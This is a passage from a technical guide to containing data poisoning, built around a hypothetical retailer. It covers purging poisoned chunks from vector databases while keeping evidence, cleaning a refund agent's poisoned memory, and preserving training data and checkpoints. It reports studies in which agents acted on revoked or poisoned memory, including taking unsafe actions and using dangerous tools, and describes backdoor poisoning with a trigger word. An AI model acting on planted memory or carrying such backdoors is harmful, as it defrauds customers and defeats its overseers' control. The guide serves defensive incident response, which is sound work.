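The comparison with rebuilding an index is also uneven. A full rebuild gets the same leakage score as soft deletion because the comparison assumes an attacker copied the files beforehand. But an attacker who copied them before a key rotation could read them too, as the researchers acknowledge. They also list other limits. The encrypted embeddings stay in the graph and reduce the share of correct results among the top ten to 90.4% until someone repairs the links or removes those embeddings. The key may survive because SQLite, a small database that many programs use for settings, leaves deleted entries readable on disk until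 it overwrites them. The largest test had 100,000 records, far fewer than many commercial systems hold.

Key rotation is hard deletion, so it would be the wrong tool for the retailer at this stage. It would make the 12 embeddings useless as evidence within milliseconds. It becomes useful at the end of a case, when the retailer no longer needs the records and has to prove it has disposed of them.

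### When databases finish the deletion

Background compaction eventually removes soft-deleted records from disk by rewriting the data without them, and new data can destroy them too. *Curator* (2024) explains that an HNSW index may reuse a deleted embedding's slot for a new embedding, overwriting the old one. A routine upload of product pages could therefore erase a poisoned embedding before any clean-up runs.

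The timing depends on the product and its settings.

| Database | When deleted embeddings go | How to delay it | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qdrant | When any background rebuild includes them | Set the collection's `max_optimization_threads` to 0 | Defaults in the configuration file don't reach existing collections |
| Weaviate | In a clean-up that runs every 300 seconds by default | Raise `cleanupIntervalSeconds`, or set a high minimum number of deletions per cycle | The stored objects have a separate clean-up |
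| PostgreSQL with pgvector | When PostgreSQL vacuums the table | Switch off automatic vacuuming for that table | A script or an administrator can still start one |
| Milvus | During compaction, which is on by default | Turn off `dataCoord.enableCompaction`, or set a retention period | Setting names may differ between versions |

Qdrant divides a collection into segments, and every time it rebuilds a segment, it drops the records marked as deleted. Qdrant's *Optimizer*, a page of its documentation, describes a vacuum process that rebuilds a segment once more than 20% of its records are marked as deleted, provided it has at least 1,000 records. The retailer's 12 chunks could make up at most 1.2% of such a segment, so deleting them would not trigger the vacuum process on its own. Three other processes also rebuild segments, to index new data, merge small segments or apply changed settings. An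 engineer who reads only about the vacuum process could therefore misjudge the risk. If the engineer adjusts the HNSW settings during the incident, Qdrant starts rebuilding the older segments and drops the chunks that were being kept as evidence.

While these processes are paused, Qdrant stops building indexes for new data, so searches have to scan more of it. In one optional mode, new pages also stay hidden until Qdrant has indexed them. Freezing ingestion limits both effects. There may also be a backlog when the processes resume. In a Qdrant benchmark with 1.76 million passages, searches took hundreds of milliseconds, and sometimes several seconds, while Qdrant worked through the backlog from a bulk upload.

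With Weaviate's default, the retailer would have at most about five minutes before the next clean-up cycle starts. Weaviate's documentation page *Vector index* describes a minimum number of deletions per cycle, intended to prevent unnecessary cycles. Setting that minimum well above 12 should stop the retailer's chunks alone from triggering a cycle. These settings govern the graph, but a forum reply to EVAi_Developer-1 in *Storage Size Not Reducing After Deleting Content Chunks in Weaviate* explains that the database's underlying storage doesn't free the space of deleted objects immediately either. A chunk's text may therefore remain in storage after the chunk is removed from the graph, though this isn't guaranteed.

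The developer kernelmaker has traced the process in pgvector's source code. During a vacuum, pgvector scans every index page for entries whose rows are gone, then repairs the graph around them. The Milvus settings in the table come from DZone's *how to compact data in milvus*, which is undated and describes an older version, so an engineer should check them against the documentation for the version in use.

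Administrators can also cause this loss manually. A reply in *Removing items from k-NN index*, a thread on the forum for the search engine OpenSearch, recommends a forced merge for users who can't wait for background merges to remove deleted documents. That is sensible in routine operation, but during an incident, someone who forces a merge to free disk space could destroy the evidence.

Soft deletion is therefore unreliable for both erasing and preserving data. It doesn't satisfy a customer's right to erasure, because anyone who can read the disk may be able to recover the record. Investigators can't rely on it to keep evidence either, because the record may be gone in five minutes. If an engineer has already deleted the 12 chunks, responders may still be able to recover them. They should immediately stop all writes to the database, pause compaction and copy the raw files. An export through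 the normal query interface won't help, because that interface hides deleted records.

### Five ways to take out the 12 chunks

The retailer has five main options, each of which would stop the assistant's vector search from returning the chunks if it worked as intended. The times in the table are assumptions for the retailer's case.

| Method | What searches may still return | What evidence survives | Time and service lost | How it commonly fails |
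|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata flag with a query filter | The chunks, in any application without the filter | Everything except the original metadata, which the flag alters | Minutes, and only the flagged pages | A second application omits the filter |
| Move to a separate collection | The chunks, if an application searches every collection | Text and embeddings, if the move copies them exactly | Minutes, and only the moved pages | The software assigns new identifiers or recomputes the embeddings |
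| Soft deletion | The text, through a separate keyword index | The contents, until compaction or a new record destroys them | Seconds, and only the deleted pages | A background job removes the evidence |
| Rebuild without the chunks | Nothing, if the rebuild covers every index and replica | Everything in the old index, if engineers keep it | About 30 minutes, with slower searches | The rebuild reads the 3 documents from the source again |
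| Rollback to an earlier snapshot | Nothing, if the snapshot predates the delivery | Everything in the current index, if engineers set it aside first | Minutes to hours, and every page added since | The restore overwrites the current index |

A metadata flag is quick to add because a database can often change a record's labels without touching its place in the index. *Accurate and Efficient Metadata Filtering in Pinecone's Serverless Vector Database* (Ingber and Liberty, 2025) describes a service that works this way and applies filters when a query arrives. But a flag changes the stored record, so if an engineer adds `quarantined: true` to a chunk before hashing it, nobody can check the original metadata afterwards. A read-time filter that keeps its list of identifiers outside the store avoids this problem.

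Filtering can also leave the model with too few chunks. Suppose the assistant fetches the nearest 5 chunks and then drops any on the list. For some refund questions all 5 are poisoned, so the model gets nothing and may make up an answer. With 12 chunks on the list, fetching 17 always leaves at least 5. Filtering inside the database doesn't necessarily solve this. pgvector applies the filter after it searches the index, and its HNSW search keeps 40 candidates by default. Dropping 12 of the 40 leaves 28, which is more than enough. But early in the incident the retailer was blocking all 400 chunks from the supplier feed, and for a question about the supplier's products, all 40 candidates could come from the feed and be dropped. Since version 0.8.0, pgvector has had an optional setting that continues the search until it finds enough permitted results or reaches a limit, 20,000 records by default.

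Moving the chunks to a new collection has risks. Vector databases generally move data by copying it and then deleting the original, which stays in the first collection as a soft-deleted record. If the copying software also recomputes the embeddings, the investigator loses the exact stored numbers. The new collection also needs its own access rules, because if the assistant's account can search it, a single configuration mistake could expose the chunks to customers.

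Rebuilding gives the cleanest index, but only if the underlying data is clean. In PostgreSQL, the `REINDEX` command rebuilds the index from the rows in the table, so if the 12 poisoned rows are still there, they will be indexed again. DigitalOcean's *How to Create a Vector Index* recommends this command after a change of embedding model. pgvector also supports partial indexes, which cover only the rows that meet a condition, such as not being in quarantine. The quarantined rows stay in the table for investigators. But PostgreSQL uses a partial index only for queries that include the condition, and a query without it can still return the poisoned rows from the table.

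A rollback is attractive when responders don't have a complete list of the poisoned records. The Coalition for Secure AI lists switching to a safe snapshot as an example of containment. The retailer would need a snapshot from before 03:15 on 12 September. It should restore the snapshot beside the current index and then point the assistant to the restored copy, since overwriting the current index would destroy the only copy of the index as it was during the attack. If the supplier feed is still running, the next synchronisation may bring the 3 documents back within hours.

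### Routes around the block

Suppose the retailer's call-centre staff have their own search tool, which uses the same store. If the engineers add a filter only to the customer assistant, its wrong answers stop, but the staff tool still shows the false bank details, and staff may read them out to customers who call to check. The engineers can avoid this by putting the filter in the database, where it applies to every account except the investigators'. PostgreSQL can do this with row-level security, which limits the rows each account can see. Other databases may need a shared search service that all applications must use.

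A keyword index beside the vector index is easier to overlook. Many systems run both kinds of search and merge the results, because keyword search is better with product codes and exact names. The example in the pgvector documentation runs the keyword search as a separate query with its own conditions, so a filter on the vector query doesn't affect it. The poisoned pages repeat "refund" and "bank details" many times, so they would rank well. Deleting an embedding doesn't help if the text remains in the table that the keyword search reads.

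Replicas can make a removal fail intermittently. If one of three replicas missed the update and the system spreads questions evenly, about a third of refund questions still go to a server that searches the 12 chunks. An engineer who tries one question and gets a clean answer could conclude that the removal worked. The engineers should query each replica directly, by chunk identifier and by the false account number.

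None of the five methods clears the answer cache, so the assistant has to keep bypassing it until the engineers have copied and emptied it.

### The order of work for the retailer

The filter has already stopped the wrong answers, so the responders can delay the deletion until they have checked the copy, even if that takes days, unless a law requires them to erase something sooner.

1. **Filter.** At 10:02 on 14 September, the on-call engineer turns on the read-time filter, with its list of identifiers stored outside the database. The engineer then freezes ingestion and pauses compaction. On Qdrant, the engineer checks the list of running and recently completed optimisations, because a rebuild may already be under way or may have removed something earlier.
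2. **Snapshot.** From 10:04 to 10:49, the engineer copies the document store, both search indexes and the logs. This should be a copy of the underlying files or a full database snapshot. The engineer should check whether a snapshot includes soft-deleted records, since the attacker may have replaced an earlier version of a page.
3. **Hash.** The engineer hashes the original file and extracted text of each of the 3 documents, and the text, metadata and stored embedding of each of the 12 chunks. That makes 3 × 2 + 12 × 3 = 42 hashes, plus one for the snapshot. For chunks that the responders already know about, this can happen while the snapshot is running. They can take any they identify later from the snapshot.
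4. **Export.** The engineer copies the 3 documents and 12 chunks to the quarantine store, with the embeddings in their original binary form. At 3,072 bytes each, the embeddings come to about 37 kilobytes.
5. **Verify the copy.** A second person recomputes all 43 hashes from the copies and restores the snapshot on an isolated machine. The restored store should contain 200,000 chunks. With the encoder from the time of the incident, the first customer's question should bring back the same 5 chunks with almost the same scores. If the restore fails, the live index is still there to copy again.
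6. **Remove.** The engineer deletes the 12 chunks and the 3 documents from the live store, then builds a new vector index and a new keyword index from what is left. Each replica should report 199,988 chunks.

Before switching the assistant to the new indexes, the engineers run replay tests, which ask the system the original questions again. They keep the old index files until a second copy of the snapshot is in storage that the database administrators can't alter. They turn compaction back on only after that, because it will destroy whatever remains of the 12 chunks in the live database. They leave the filter on afterwards, because an old backup or a replica that was offline could bring the chunks back.

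## Quarantining an agent's memory

The retailer's engineers have removed the 12 poisoned chunks from the search indexes. Suppose the retailer also runs a refund agent, which emails customers who received too large a refund and tells them where to return the excess. The agent has a memory of 40 entries. At 11:20 on 12 September, it read one of the false help pages and saved the account number from that page as entry 31. That night, a scheduled job combined entry 31 and eight genuine entries into a summary, saved as entry 36. The next day, the agent emailed the false bank details to 9 customers and noted this in entry 38. It also saved a lesson in entry 40, which was to reuse the bank details from the last email.

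Removing the chunks from the document store affects none of this, because the agent no longer needs the help page and the emails have already reached the customers.

### How one entry becomes several

A document store changes when someone uploads or edits a document, but an agent's memory can change every time the agent works. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four channels through which content enters memory and six classes of attack that use them. One class plants a false record of how the agent handled an earlier case, which then serves as a precedent. Another uses text that stands out enough to survive when the system compresses its history. Agents that write and retrieve memories more aggressively were easier to exploit.

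Saving a record can also change its meaning. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a supplier's PDF with payment instructions that are valid only until 30 June. If the agent saves the payment details without the date, a temporary instruction becomes a permanent rule, and the payment for a July invoice goes to an obsolete account. A word-for-word comparison with the PDF would show nothing false in the memory entry, because the fault is a missing date.

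The same content can be stored in quite different forms. In one of their cases, an attacker planted a rule about sharing smart-home data in four memory systems. One stored it as a line in a text file, another as a database row with an embedding, and a third as a row linked to separate rows for names and topics. The fourth had a model add keywords and tags, then kept the resulting note in both a JSON file and a vector database, so an engineer would have to remove it from both.

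An agent carries more than its memory between sessions. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) also counts permissions, credentials, lists of open tasks, the triggers that make an agent act unprompted, and commitments in the outside world, such as a calendar reminder or a half-completed purchase. It argues that these commitments must remain traceable to the records that led to them. If the refund agent has scheduled reminders to the 9 customers, cleaning its memory won't cancel them.

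### Why marking an entry may not work

The simplest way to quarantine the four entries would be to mark them invalid and leave them where they are. Some memory systems already do this when a fact changes. Shen and colleagues tested whether such a mark keeps a record from reaching the agent in five systems: Graphiti, Zep (which uses the same engine), mem0, langmem and cognee.

Each system received an old company policy and its replacement. In one scenario, the old policy allowed a software release after one review and the new one did not. The agent queried the memory with an ordinary question, got back the text of the matching records without status labels, and chose between a safe and an unsafe action. Each of the nine models ran each of the nine scenarios ten times, for a total of 810 trials per system under each defence.

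The researchers loaded the policies in two ways. In direct insertion, they wrote the records in the system's own format, with the old one marked as revoked where the format allowed it. In indirect insertion, they supplied plain text that described the change and left the system to work out that the old policy no longer applied. Revocation failed in three ways:

| Failure | Where it happened | Consequence for a quarantine |
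|---|---|---|
| The system never records the revocation | cognee, langmem and mem0 after indirect insertion, in all nine scenarios | A filter has no mark to look for |
| The system records it but hides it from the application | Zep, which recorded it in six of the nine scenarios | The application can't filter on the mark |
| The application can see the mark, but the search ignores it | Graphiti by default, and mem0 with its own filter switched off | Every application has to add a filter |

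Graphiti and mem0, the two systems in the last row, returned the revoked policy in every scenario and ranked it above the current one. Shen and colleagues suggest this happened because old policies tended to use more absolute wording, which similarity search favours. The agent took the unsafe action in 44.2% of trials with Graphiti and 42.1% with mem0.

The researchers got the mem0 result after turning off a filter that normally hides expired records. With the filter on and the same data, there were no unsafe actions. The paper's claim that no system enforces revocation by default is therefore too strong for mem0 when someone has marked the record directly. After direct insertion, cognee and langmem were also safe, but only because they deleted the old policy, so a retailer that relied on them would lose its evidence.

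These records were outdated policies that the organisation itself had written, not attacks. A poisoned entry might rank higher or lower in a search, and a model might be more or less inclined to follow it, so the percentages don't predict how much harm a badly quarantined entry would do. But a search that ignores revocation marks does so regardless of who wrote the record, and it would also ignore a quarantine mark of the same kind. In one of the nine scenarios, which came close to an attack, the revoked record was an instruction to grant access, and the agent obeyed it in 115 of 180 trials across the two systems.

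### Defences before and after the search

Shen and colleagues compared several defences on Graphiti and on mem0 with its filter off. Each figure below covers 1,620 trials after direct insertion.

| Defence | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| An instruction to disregard outdated facts | 37.2% |
| A check that can block the action the agent has chosen | 18.1% |
| A search filter that excludes marked records | 0% |
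| The researchers' own guard, which checks records as the agent reads them | 0% |

The instruction made little difference because the model had two conflicting policies and nothing to show which was out of date. The check on actions did better, but the researchers gave it the text of the revoked policies, which a real check would not have. Using a more capable model was not reliable protection either. The rates for individual models ranged from 15% to 60%, and both the lowest and the highest came from the cheaper, faster group.

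Five scenarios also had a rule in the system prompt that forbade the unsafe action. The agent still took it in 12.9% of those trials, compared with 81.0% in the four scenarios without a rule. The scenarios differed in other ways, so this comparison doesn't measure the effect of the rule. Most of the violations came from one scenario about deleting backups, where the rule allowed an exception.

The guard sits between the agent and its memory and withholds records without deleting them. It first withholds any record that carries a revocation mark. It then looks for pairs of records that contradict each other on the same subject and withholds the older one. If it can't determine which is older, it keeps both and reports the conflict. The guard's zero in the table adds little to the evidence for the filter, because the guard's first stage checks for the same revocation mark as the filter.

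The second stage is useful when there is no mark. After indirect insertion, the guard prevented every unsafe action in 810 trials on each of the two mem0 configurations, where the filter had let through 5 and 24. On Zep, it only reduced unsafe actions from 364 to 315. Across all the configurations, it also wrongly withheld 22 of the 132 current records that the searches returned after indirect insertion, or one in six.

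The retailer should use only the first stage, because a poisoned entry is usually newer than the genuine one it contradicts. If the refund agent saved the correct account number in January and the false one in September, the second stage would withhold the correct number. An early version of the guard made a similar error with a system that supplied no dates. It inferred age from the order of the search results, withheld the current policy, and raised the rate of unsafe actions from 0% to 100%.

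The engineers can avoid these difficulties by storing a list of identifiers outside the memory. They can add entries 31, 36, 38 and 40 to the read-time filter they used for the chunks. This filter also works on Zep if each returned record has a stable identifier.

### What the agent writes after reading the poison

In the main tests, the agent made one decision and saved nothing. Real agents often record their decisions, so Shen and colleagues ran a second experiment on Graphiti. When an agent chose the unsafe action, the researchers saved its decision to memory and gave new agents three related tasks in turn, with the search filter on.

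When the decision was saved as an explicit record, the new agents acted unsafely in 72%, 80% and 83% of runs on the three tasks. The filter still removed the revoked policy, but the saved decision was a new, unmarked record containing the same instruction.

The effect was much smaller when they passed the decision through Graphiti's normal process for extracting memories. Graphiti stored only 43 of 358 decisions and automatically marked 21 of those as superseded. The rates with the filter on were then 8%, 8% and 13%. Results for an application that keeps its own log of decisions in the agent's memory should therefore be closer to the first set. This experiment used only Graphiti, and other systems may keep more or fewer of an agent's decisions.

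At the retailer, entry 38 is a saved decision of this kind. If the engineers withhold only entry 31, the agent can still find the false account number in its note about the emails. Entry 40 is harder to find because it doesn't contain the number, only an instruction to reuse the last bank details.

A second agent isn't an independent check if it uses the same memory. In another test, a reviewer agent answered a separately worded question about what the policy required, without seeing the first agent's proposal. In 341 of the 354 runs where the first agent chose the unsafe action, the reviewer chose it too. When the filter was on for every agent, none acted unsafely in 810 runs. The filter therefore has to cover all software that reads the memory, including the refund agent, the reviewer and the summarising job.

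Blocking dangerous commands instead of the memory didn't help in a test by Shen and colleagues. They gave agents simulated tools, and the agents used a dangerous one in 62 of 360 runs. A rule against dangerous shell commands left that number unchanged, because the revoked policies permitted harmful actions that the rule didn't cover. The search filter reduced the number to 8.

### How much a repair removes, and what it damages

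Deleting the poisoned entry worked well in *MemPoison*, but that experiment started with the entry already identified. An agent that has to find and repair the damage on its own does much worse, mainly because it damages good entries.

Chen and colleagues tested this with 310 cases on 24 configurations, which combined two agent frameworks, four memory systems and three models. In each case, an agent met malicious content during an ordinary task and could save it to memory. If it did, the researchers made two copies of the poisoned memory. They used one to see whether the content led to harm in a later task, and asked the agent to repair the other. The repair request was the same every time and didn't identify the malicious entry.

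The malicious content reached memory in 84.2% of cases, and in 50.3% the attack went all the way to a harmful result. The repairs of the poisoned memories came out as follows, averaged over the configurations:

- The agent removed or neutralised the malicious meaning in 86.3% of cases.
- It kept every genuine memory on the researchers' list in 62.5%.
- It did both in 56.1%.

In about 30% of cases, the agent removed the poison but also lost a memory it should have kept. Someone who tested only whether the attack still worked would have counted those repairs as successes. The standard was strict, since losing a single required memory counted as a failure.

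The result depended on more than the memory system. With the memory system A-MEM and the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the success rate was 87.6% in the OpenClaw framework and 21.2% in Hermes. A retailer can rely on a published figure for its memory product only if the figure comes from the same combination of memory system, model and framework.

The exact numbers warrant caution because the researchers ran each case only once per configuration, and because DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the three models under test, also judged most of the outcomes. On a sample of 500, it agreed with one human annotator 90.6% of the time and with another 91.8%.

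For the retailer, the genuine entries lost in a cleanup matter more than the average results. If the refund agent cleans up its own memory and deletes a genuine customer instruction, it may be weeks before anyone notices. The engineers should repair a copy of the memory, compare it with the original entry by entry, and keep everything they remove.

### Scoring a recovery

Munirathinam has proposed a single score for weighing removal against damage. He built a benchmark called PurgeBench, which puts 30 poisoned entries of five classes into an agent's memory, applies a recovery procedure and calculates:

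Recovery score = H(E, U) × R

E is the share of poison eradicated, U is the share of useful memory retained, and R measures resistance to re-emergence. All three range from 0 to 1. H is the harmonic mean of E and U, 2EU ÷ (E + U), which is low whenever E or U is low. H is zero if nothing is done, because E = 0, and also if the memory is wiped, because U = 0.

Take a procedure that removes 24 of the 30 poisoned entries and keeps 90 of 100 genuine ones, with R = 0.75:

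- E = 24 ÷ 30 = 0.8
- U = 90 ÷ 100 = 0.9
- H = (2 × 0.8 × 0.9) ÷ (0.8 + 0.9) = 1.44 ÷ 1.7 = 0.847
- Score = 0.847 × 0.75 = 0.64

These inputs are invented, but 0.64 was the highest score among the seven procedures Munirathinam tested. His paper doesn't give the three components of that score, and other combinations give the same total. For example, a procedure with E = 0.8 that kept every genuine entry would also score 0.64 if R were 0.72. A responder choosing a procedure needs the components, because losing genuine entries and letting poison return require different repairs.

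The highest-scoring procedure removed every entry from an untrusted source. Content detectors from OWASP's Agent Memory Guard scored only 0.036. They look for signs of injected commands and leaked secrets, but the poison in this test consisted of plausible false facts. The retailer's false account number is the same kind of poison.

Removing entries by source dealt with four of the five classes. The fifth consisted of instructions embedded in otherwise genuine memories from trusted sources. No automatic procedure removed any of these instructions without also deleting the genuine fact. Munirathinam's recovery tool sets aside suspected entries of this class for a person to read. It can also preview its changes, and its deletions are reversible by default.

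The result comes from Munirathinam's test of his own format, and it depends on knowing which sources to distrust. The retailer trusted its supplier feed until the first complaint. If the retailer's system labels a summary such as entry 36 as the agent's own work, a search for entries from the supplier would miss it.

### Rolling back and rebuilding

Another option is to roll the whole memory back to its state before the poisoning. Few agent systems seem able to do this properly. Ding and colleagues reviewed 435 works and found that research focuses more on how agents accumulate and retrieve information than on how they recover from errors. They call rollback "the rarest capability" in the life of a stored record.

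Restoring the refund agent's memory to 11:00 on 12 September would remove the 10 entries it has written since, of which four are harmful and six are genuine. The agent would also lose its record of emailing the 9 customers, so it might email them again with the correct account number without explaining why the earlier one was wrong. If the snapshot includes permissions, restoring it could bring back access that someone has since withdrawn. A rollback still makes sense when so much of the memory is poisoned that responders can't pick out the bad entries, but they should first save the newer entries and review them to decide which to restore.

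*Selective Revocation and Replay* describes a more precise method. Responders supply the entries they know are bad, and the system revokes them along with everything derived from them. It then repeats only the affected writes. If it can't do this reliably, it does a broader rollback. The method doesn't detect bad entries itself, so it depends on the traceback and on records of which entries the system used to make each new one.

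To repair entry 36, the engineers should rerun the summarising job on the eight genuine entries. Deleting the false account number from the old summary would be quicker, but the false entry was also part of the model's input when it wrote the rest of the text. The model may have left out the real account number because the two conflicted. The new summary will be worded differently, so the engineers should give it a new identifier, list its eight source entries and have someone check the summary against them.

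Rolling summaries are harder to repair because the system makes each version from the previous one and the latest session record: M(t) = U(M(t−1), τ(t)). Suppose poison enters in session 5 and the responders find it after session 7. M(5), M(6) and M(7) are all suspect. They can go back to M(4) and leave out session 5:

- New M(6) = U(M(4), τ(6))
- New M(7) = U(new M(6), τ(7))

This works only if the agent didn't use the poison in sessions 6 and 7. If the agent repeated the false account number in session 6, τ(6) contains it and would contaminate the new summary too. A person would have to pick out the genuine facts from that session and enter them separately. Some systems delete the original entries after summarising them, in which case the session logs may be the only clean material left.

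### Cleaning the refund agent's memory

The retailer should first disable the agent's email tool, because each new email could cost a customer money. It can then deal with the memory in six steps.

1. **Freeze writes.** The engineers make the memory read-only and stop the jobs that summarise or merge entries. In Munirathinam's software, one such job runs every 60 seconds by default, so pausing the agent alone is not enough. If the agent has to keep working, new entries can wait for approval in a queue that searches don't cover.

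2. **Take a snapshot.** They copy and hash every store that holds part of the memory, along with session records, retrieval logs, open tasks, permissions and scheduled actions. The copy should include entries that the system has already marked as deleted or invalid.

3. **Trace the descendants.** Searching for the account number finds entries 31, 36 and 38. The retrieval logs then show which sessions read any of those three, and the engineers add everything the agent wrote in those sessions. Suppose this produces entries 37, 39 and 40. They repeat the search from the new entries until nothing further turns up. A person then reads all six and clears 37 and 39, which concern delivery dates.

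4. **Withhold at read time.** The engineers put all six entries on the filter's list as soon as they find them, and take 37 and 39 off after the review. They test the filter by asking about overpaid refunds through each agent and job that reads the memory. A success message from the memory system is not sufficient proof. In Munirathinam's tests, deleting a cognee entry by its identifier did nothing, because cognee didn't reveal the real one. An expiry command can do too much instead. With no conditions attached, it matched every entry in his connections to mem0, Letta and cognee.

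5. **Rebuild the summary.** The job runs once on the eight genuine entries, and a person checks the result. The engineers then look for the false details separately in the raw entries, summaries, embeddings and caches. *Deployment Time Memorization Foundation Model Agents* measures what remains in each of these layers separately, for deletion on privacy grounds, since a clean result in one doesn't mean the others are clean.

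6. **List the outside actions.** The responders go through the agent's tool logs for the whole period, because its own notes may be incomplete. The list for the retailer might look like this:

| What the agent did | What can be reversed | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Emailed false details to 9 customers | Nothing, but a correction may arrive before they pay | Customer service, by phone as well as email |
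| Scheduled 9 reminders | All of them, if staff cancel them in time | The engineer who runs the email system |
| Copied the account number into 9 customer records | All of them, if the old version goes into the evidence first | The customer records team |
| Led 2 customers to pay into the false account | Perhaps some of the money | The retailer's bank and the customers' banks |

The agent's memory also needs a record of these corrections, or the agent may chase the 2 customers for money they believe they have returned. A member of staff should write this record, naming the 9 customers but leaving out the false account number so that a later summary can't repeat it.

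## Poisoned training data and the models trained on it

Suppose the retailer is also training its own support model. The run started on 23 August and takes 2,000 steps a day, each of which updates the model's weights once. It saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, every 1,000 steps. Each night it takes in a new shard (a file of training data) made from the previous day's chat logs. The shard it starts reading at step 41,300, early on 13 September, contains about 500 answers with the false bank details. The next night's shard contains another 576. The engineers stop the run at step 44,000, on the morning of 14 September.

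The engineers can quarantine both shards in minutes, but the model has already learned from them. At each step, the training software adjusts the model's weights to make the text it has just read more likely, and every later step starts from the adjusted weights. The software doesn't store the effect of each record separately, so the engineers can't simply subtract the effect of the poisoned ones.

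Anyone who puts the model into service, compresses it or trains another model from it may spread the false details. The model is also evidence, because investigators can use the shards to find out what it was trained on but need the weights to find out what it learned. The engineers should withdraw every copy from use and keep at least one unaltered. The Coalition for Secure AI lists copies of model weights among the evidence to preserve, and calls it essential to track which user inputs enter training sets. In this case, the false details reached the training set through the assistant's own answers, so a search for documents from the supplier would miss them.

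### How few documents are enough

The best evidence on how many poisoned documents an attacker needs is still the 250-document study, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, published in October 2025 by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and others. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random into each training set and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

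Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets), then 400 to 900 tokens picked at random. The attack was meant to make a model write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. The largest model needed no more poisoned documents than the smallest, even though it was trained on over 20 times as much clean text.

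The pattern also held in further experiments with a different behaviour, switching from English to German. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo (trained the finished model further on a small dataset), 50 to 90 poisoned examples made the attack work more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

The researchers chose these behaviours partly because they are easy to measure, and the study didn't show a backdoor surviving the full training that turns a raw model into a commercial assistant. The retailer's case also differs because the false answers have no trigger and repeat a single false fact. The figure of 250 is therefore not a threshold for the retailer, but 1,076 false answers are enough to take seriously.

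*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a model's sensitivity to poison depends on how far training has progressed as well as on the model's size, so a single number is unlikely to fit every run. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines how an attacker could get poisoned documents into the training data by posting text on websites that accept outside contributions, and checks whether that text survives crawling and filtering. Earlier work had poisoned Wikipedia, which supplies only 0.067% of the documents in one modern training set. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) notes that these studies measured only what chatbots write, and examines whether such poison can make a finished agent carry out an action. It also cites work in which the trigger never appears in the training data, so searching the data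 for a known trigger may find nothing.

A company has to keep its whole training set as a record, because the main difficulty for investigators is how little poison there is to find. If the set had 250 poisoned documents, a random 1% sample would contain 2.5 of them on average, and there would be an 8% chance (0.99²⁵⁰) that it contained none.

A preserved copy of a poisoned document also has to keep the text exactly as it was. When researchers tested some models with strings that resembled the trigger, the models mostly behaved normally. If clean-up software had altered the trigger in the copy, the copy could fail to set off the backdoor, and an investigator might then decide that the document was harmless.

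### What to preserve

To show that particular records changed a model, an investigator has to reconstruct the training run, which takes more than the data.

| What to keep | What it helps to establish | How companies lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset version and list of shards, with hashes | Which records the model could have read | Someone replaces a file under the same name |
| Data order, and the random seeds that set it | The step at which the model first read a suspect record | The software shuffles the data and logs only the shard names |
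| Filtering and duplicate-removal code, with settings | How the poison got through, and which copies the filter removed | An update overwrites the old version |
| Checkpoints from before and after the suspect data, with the optimizer state | Whether the model changed when it read that data | The training software keeps only the newest saves |
| Training log and learning rates | Whether a rerun matches the original | A clean-up job deletes the logs when the run ends |
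| Evaluation prompts and raw outputs | When the bad behaviour first appeared | The team saves only average scores |

The same records can have different effects depending on when the model trains on them. In the 2025 study's fine-tuning experiments, poisoned examples worked best when spread throughout the run. Those concentrated at the start were mostly ineffective because later training on clean data gradually undid their effect. When the researchers cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to a sixteenth, the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80% success rate rose from 20 to 90. An investigator who retrains on poisoned records in a different order or at a different learning rate from the original run could therefore wrongly clear them.

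Recording the order need not take much space. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* derived the random seed for adding poison from each shard's name, so anyone with the same shards and code could rebuild the same dataset. The retailer could derive its shuffling seeds the same way.

The optimizer state is a set of running values, based on recent updates, that the software uses to calculate the next update. If the engineers save only the weights, they can restart training but can't continue the same run. The developers of Pythia, a family of open models, published code, intermediate checkpoints and optimizer states. The 2025 study used them to resume training a 6.9-billion-parameter model from three points and add poison at each. Four batches of entirely poisoned text were enough at every point.

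Old benchmark scores probably won't reveal the poisoning. A Pythia model with the language-switching backdoor scored within one percentage point of the clean model on eight standard tests. That is a reason to keep the checkpoints as well as the scores, since investigators who later learn what to look for can run new tests on old checkpoints.

Checkpoints are large, so training software often deletes all but the latest few. If the retailer's software keeps three, the engineers will find only the checkpoints from steps 42,000, 43,000 and 44,000, all saved after training on the false answers began. They would have no clean checkpoint to return to or compare with the poisoned model. Responders should suspend this deletion and the other clean-up jobs as soon as they suspect that the training data is poisoned.

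The Coalition for Secure AI's sample playbook for poisoned training data has software scan the dataset for anomalies and a person review the scores. It ends there, with no step for stopping the training run or copying anything. It also identifies the dataset only by its file path, so if someone later replaces the file, the record of the scan will point to different data.

### Old versions of a dataset

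Dataset versioning solves the problem of replaced files. The simplest method is to take a full snapshot every time the data changes, but this uses a lot of space. If the retailer has 1,000 shards of 1 gigabyte each and adds one a night, 30 nightly snapshots take up about 30 terabytes.

Content-addressed storage takes up much less space. It names each file by its hash and records each version as a list of hashes. It stores shards that appear in several versions only once, so the same 30 versions need about 1 terabyte. An altered shard gets a new hash, so it can't silently replace the old one, as a swapped image can in a dataset that lists only web addresses.

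However, versioning also preserves poisoned data. Suppose version 22 of the dataset includes the two poisoned shards, and the engineers create version 23 without them. Any job pinned to version 22 (set to use only that version) will still read the false answers. There may be several such jobs, because teams pin versions so that they can repeat their results. One could start months later, when a colleague reruns an old experiment.

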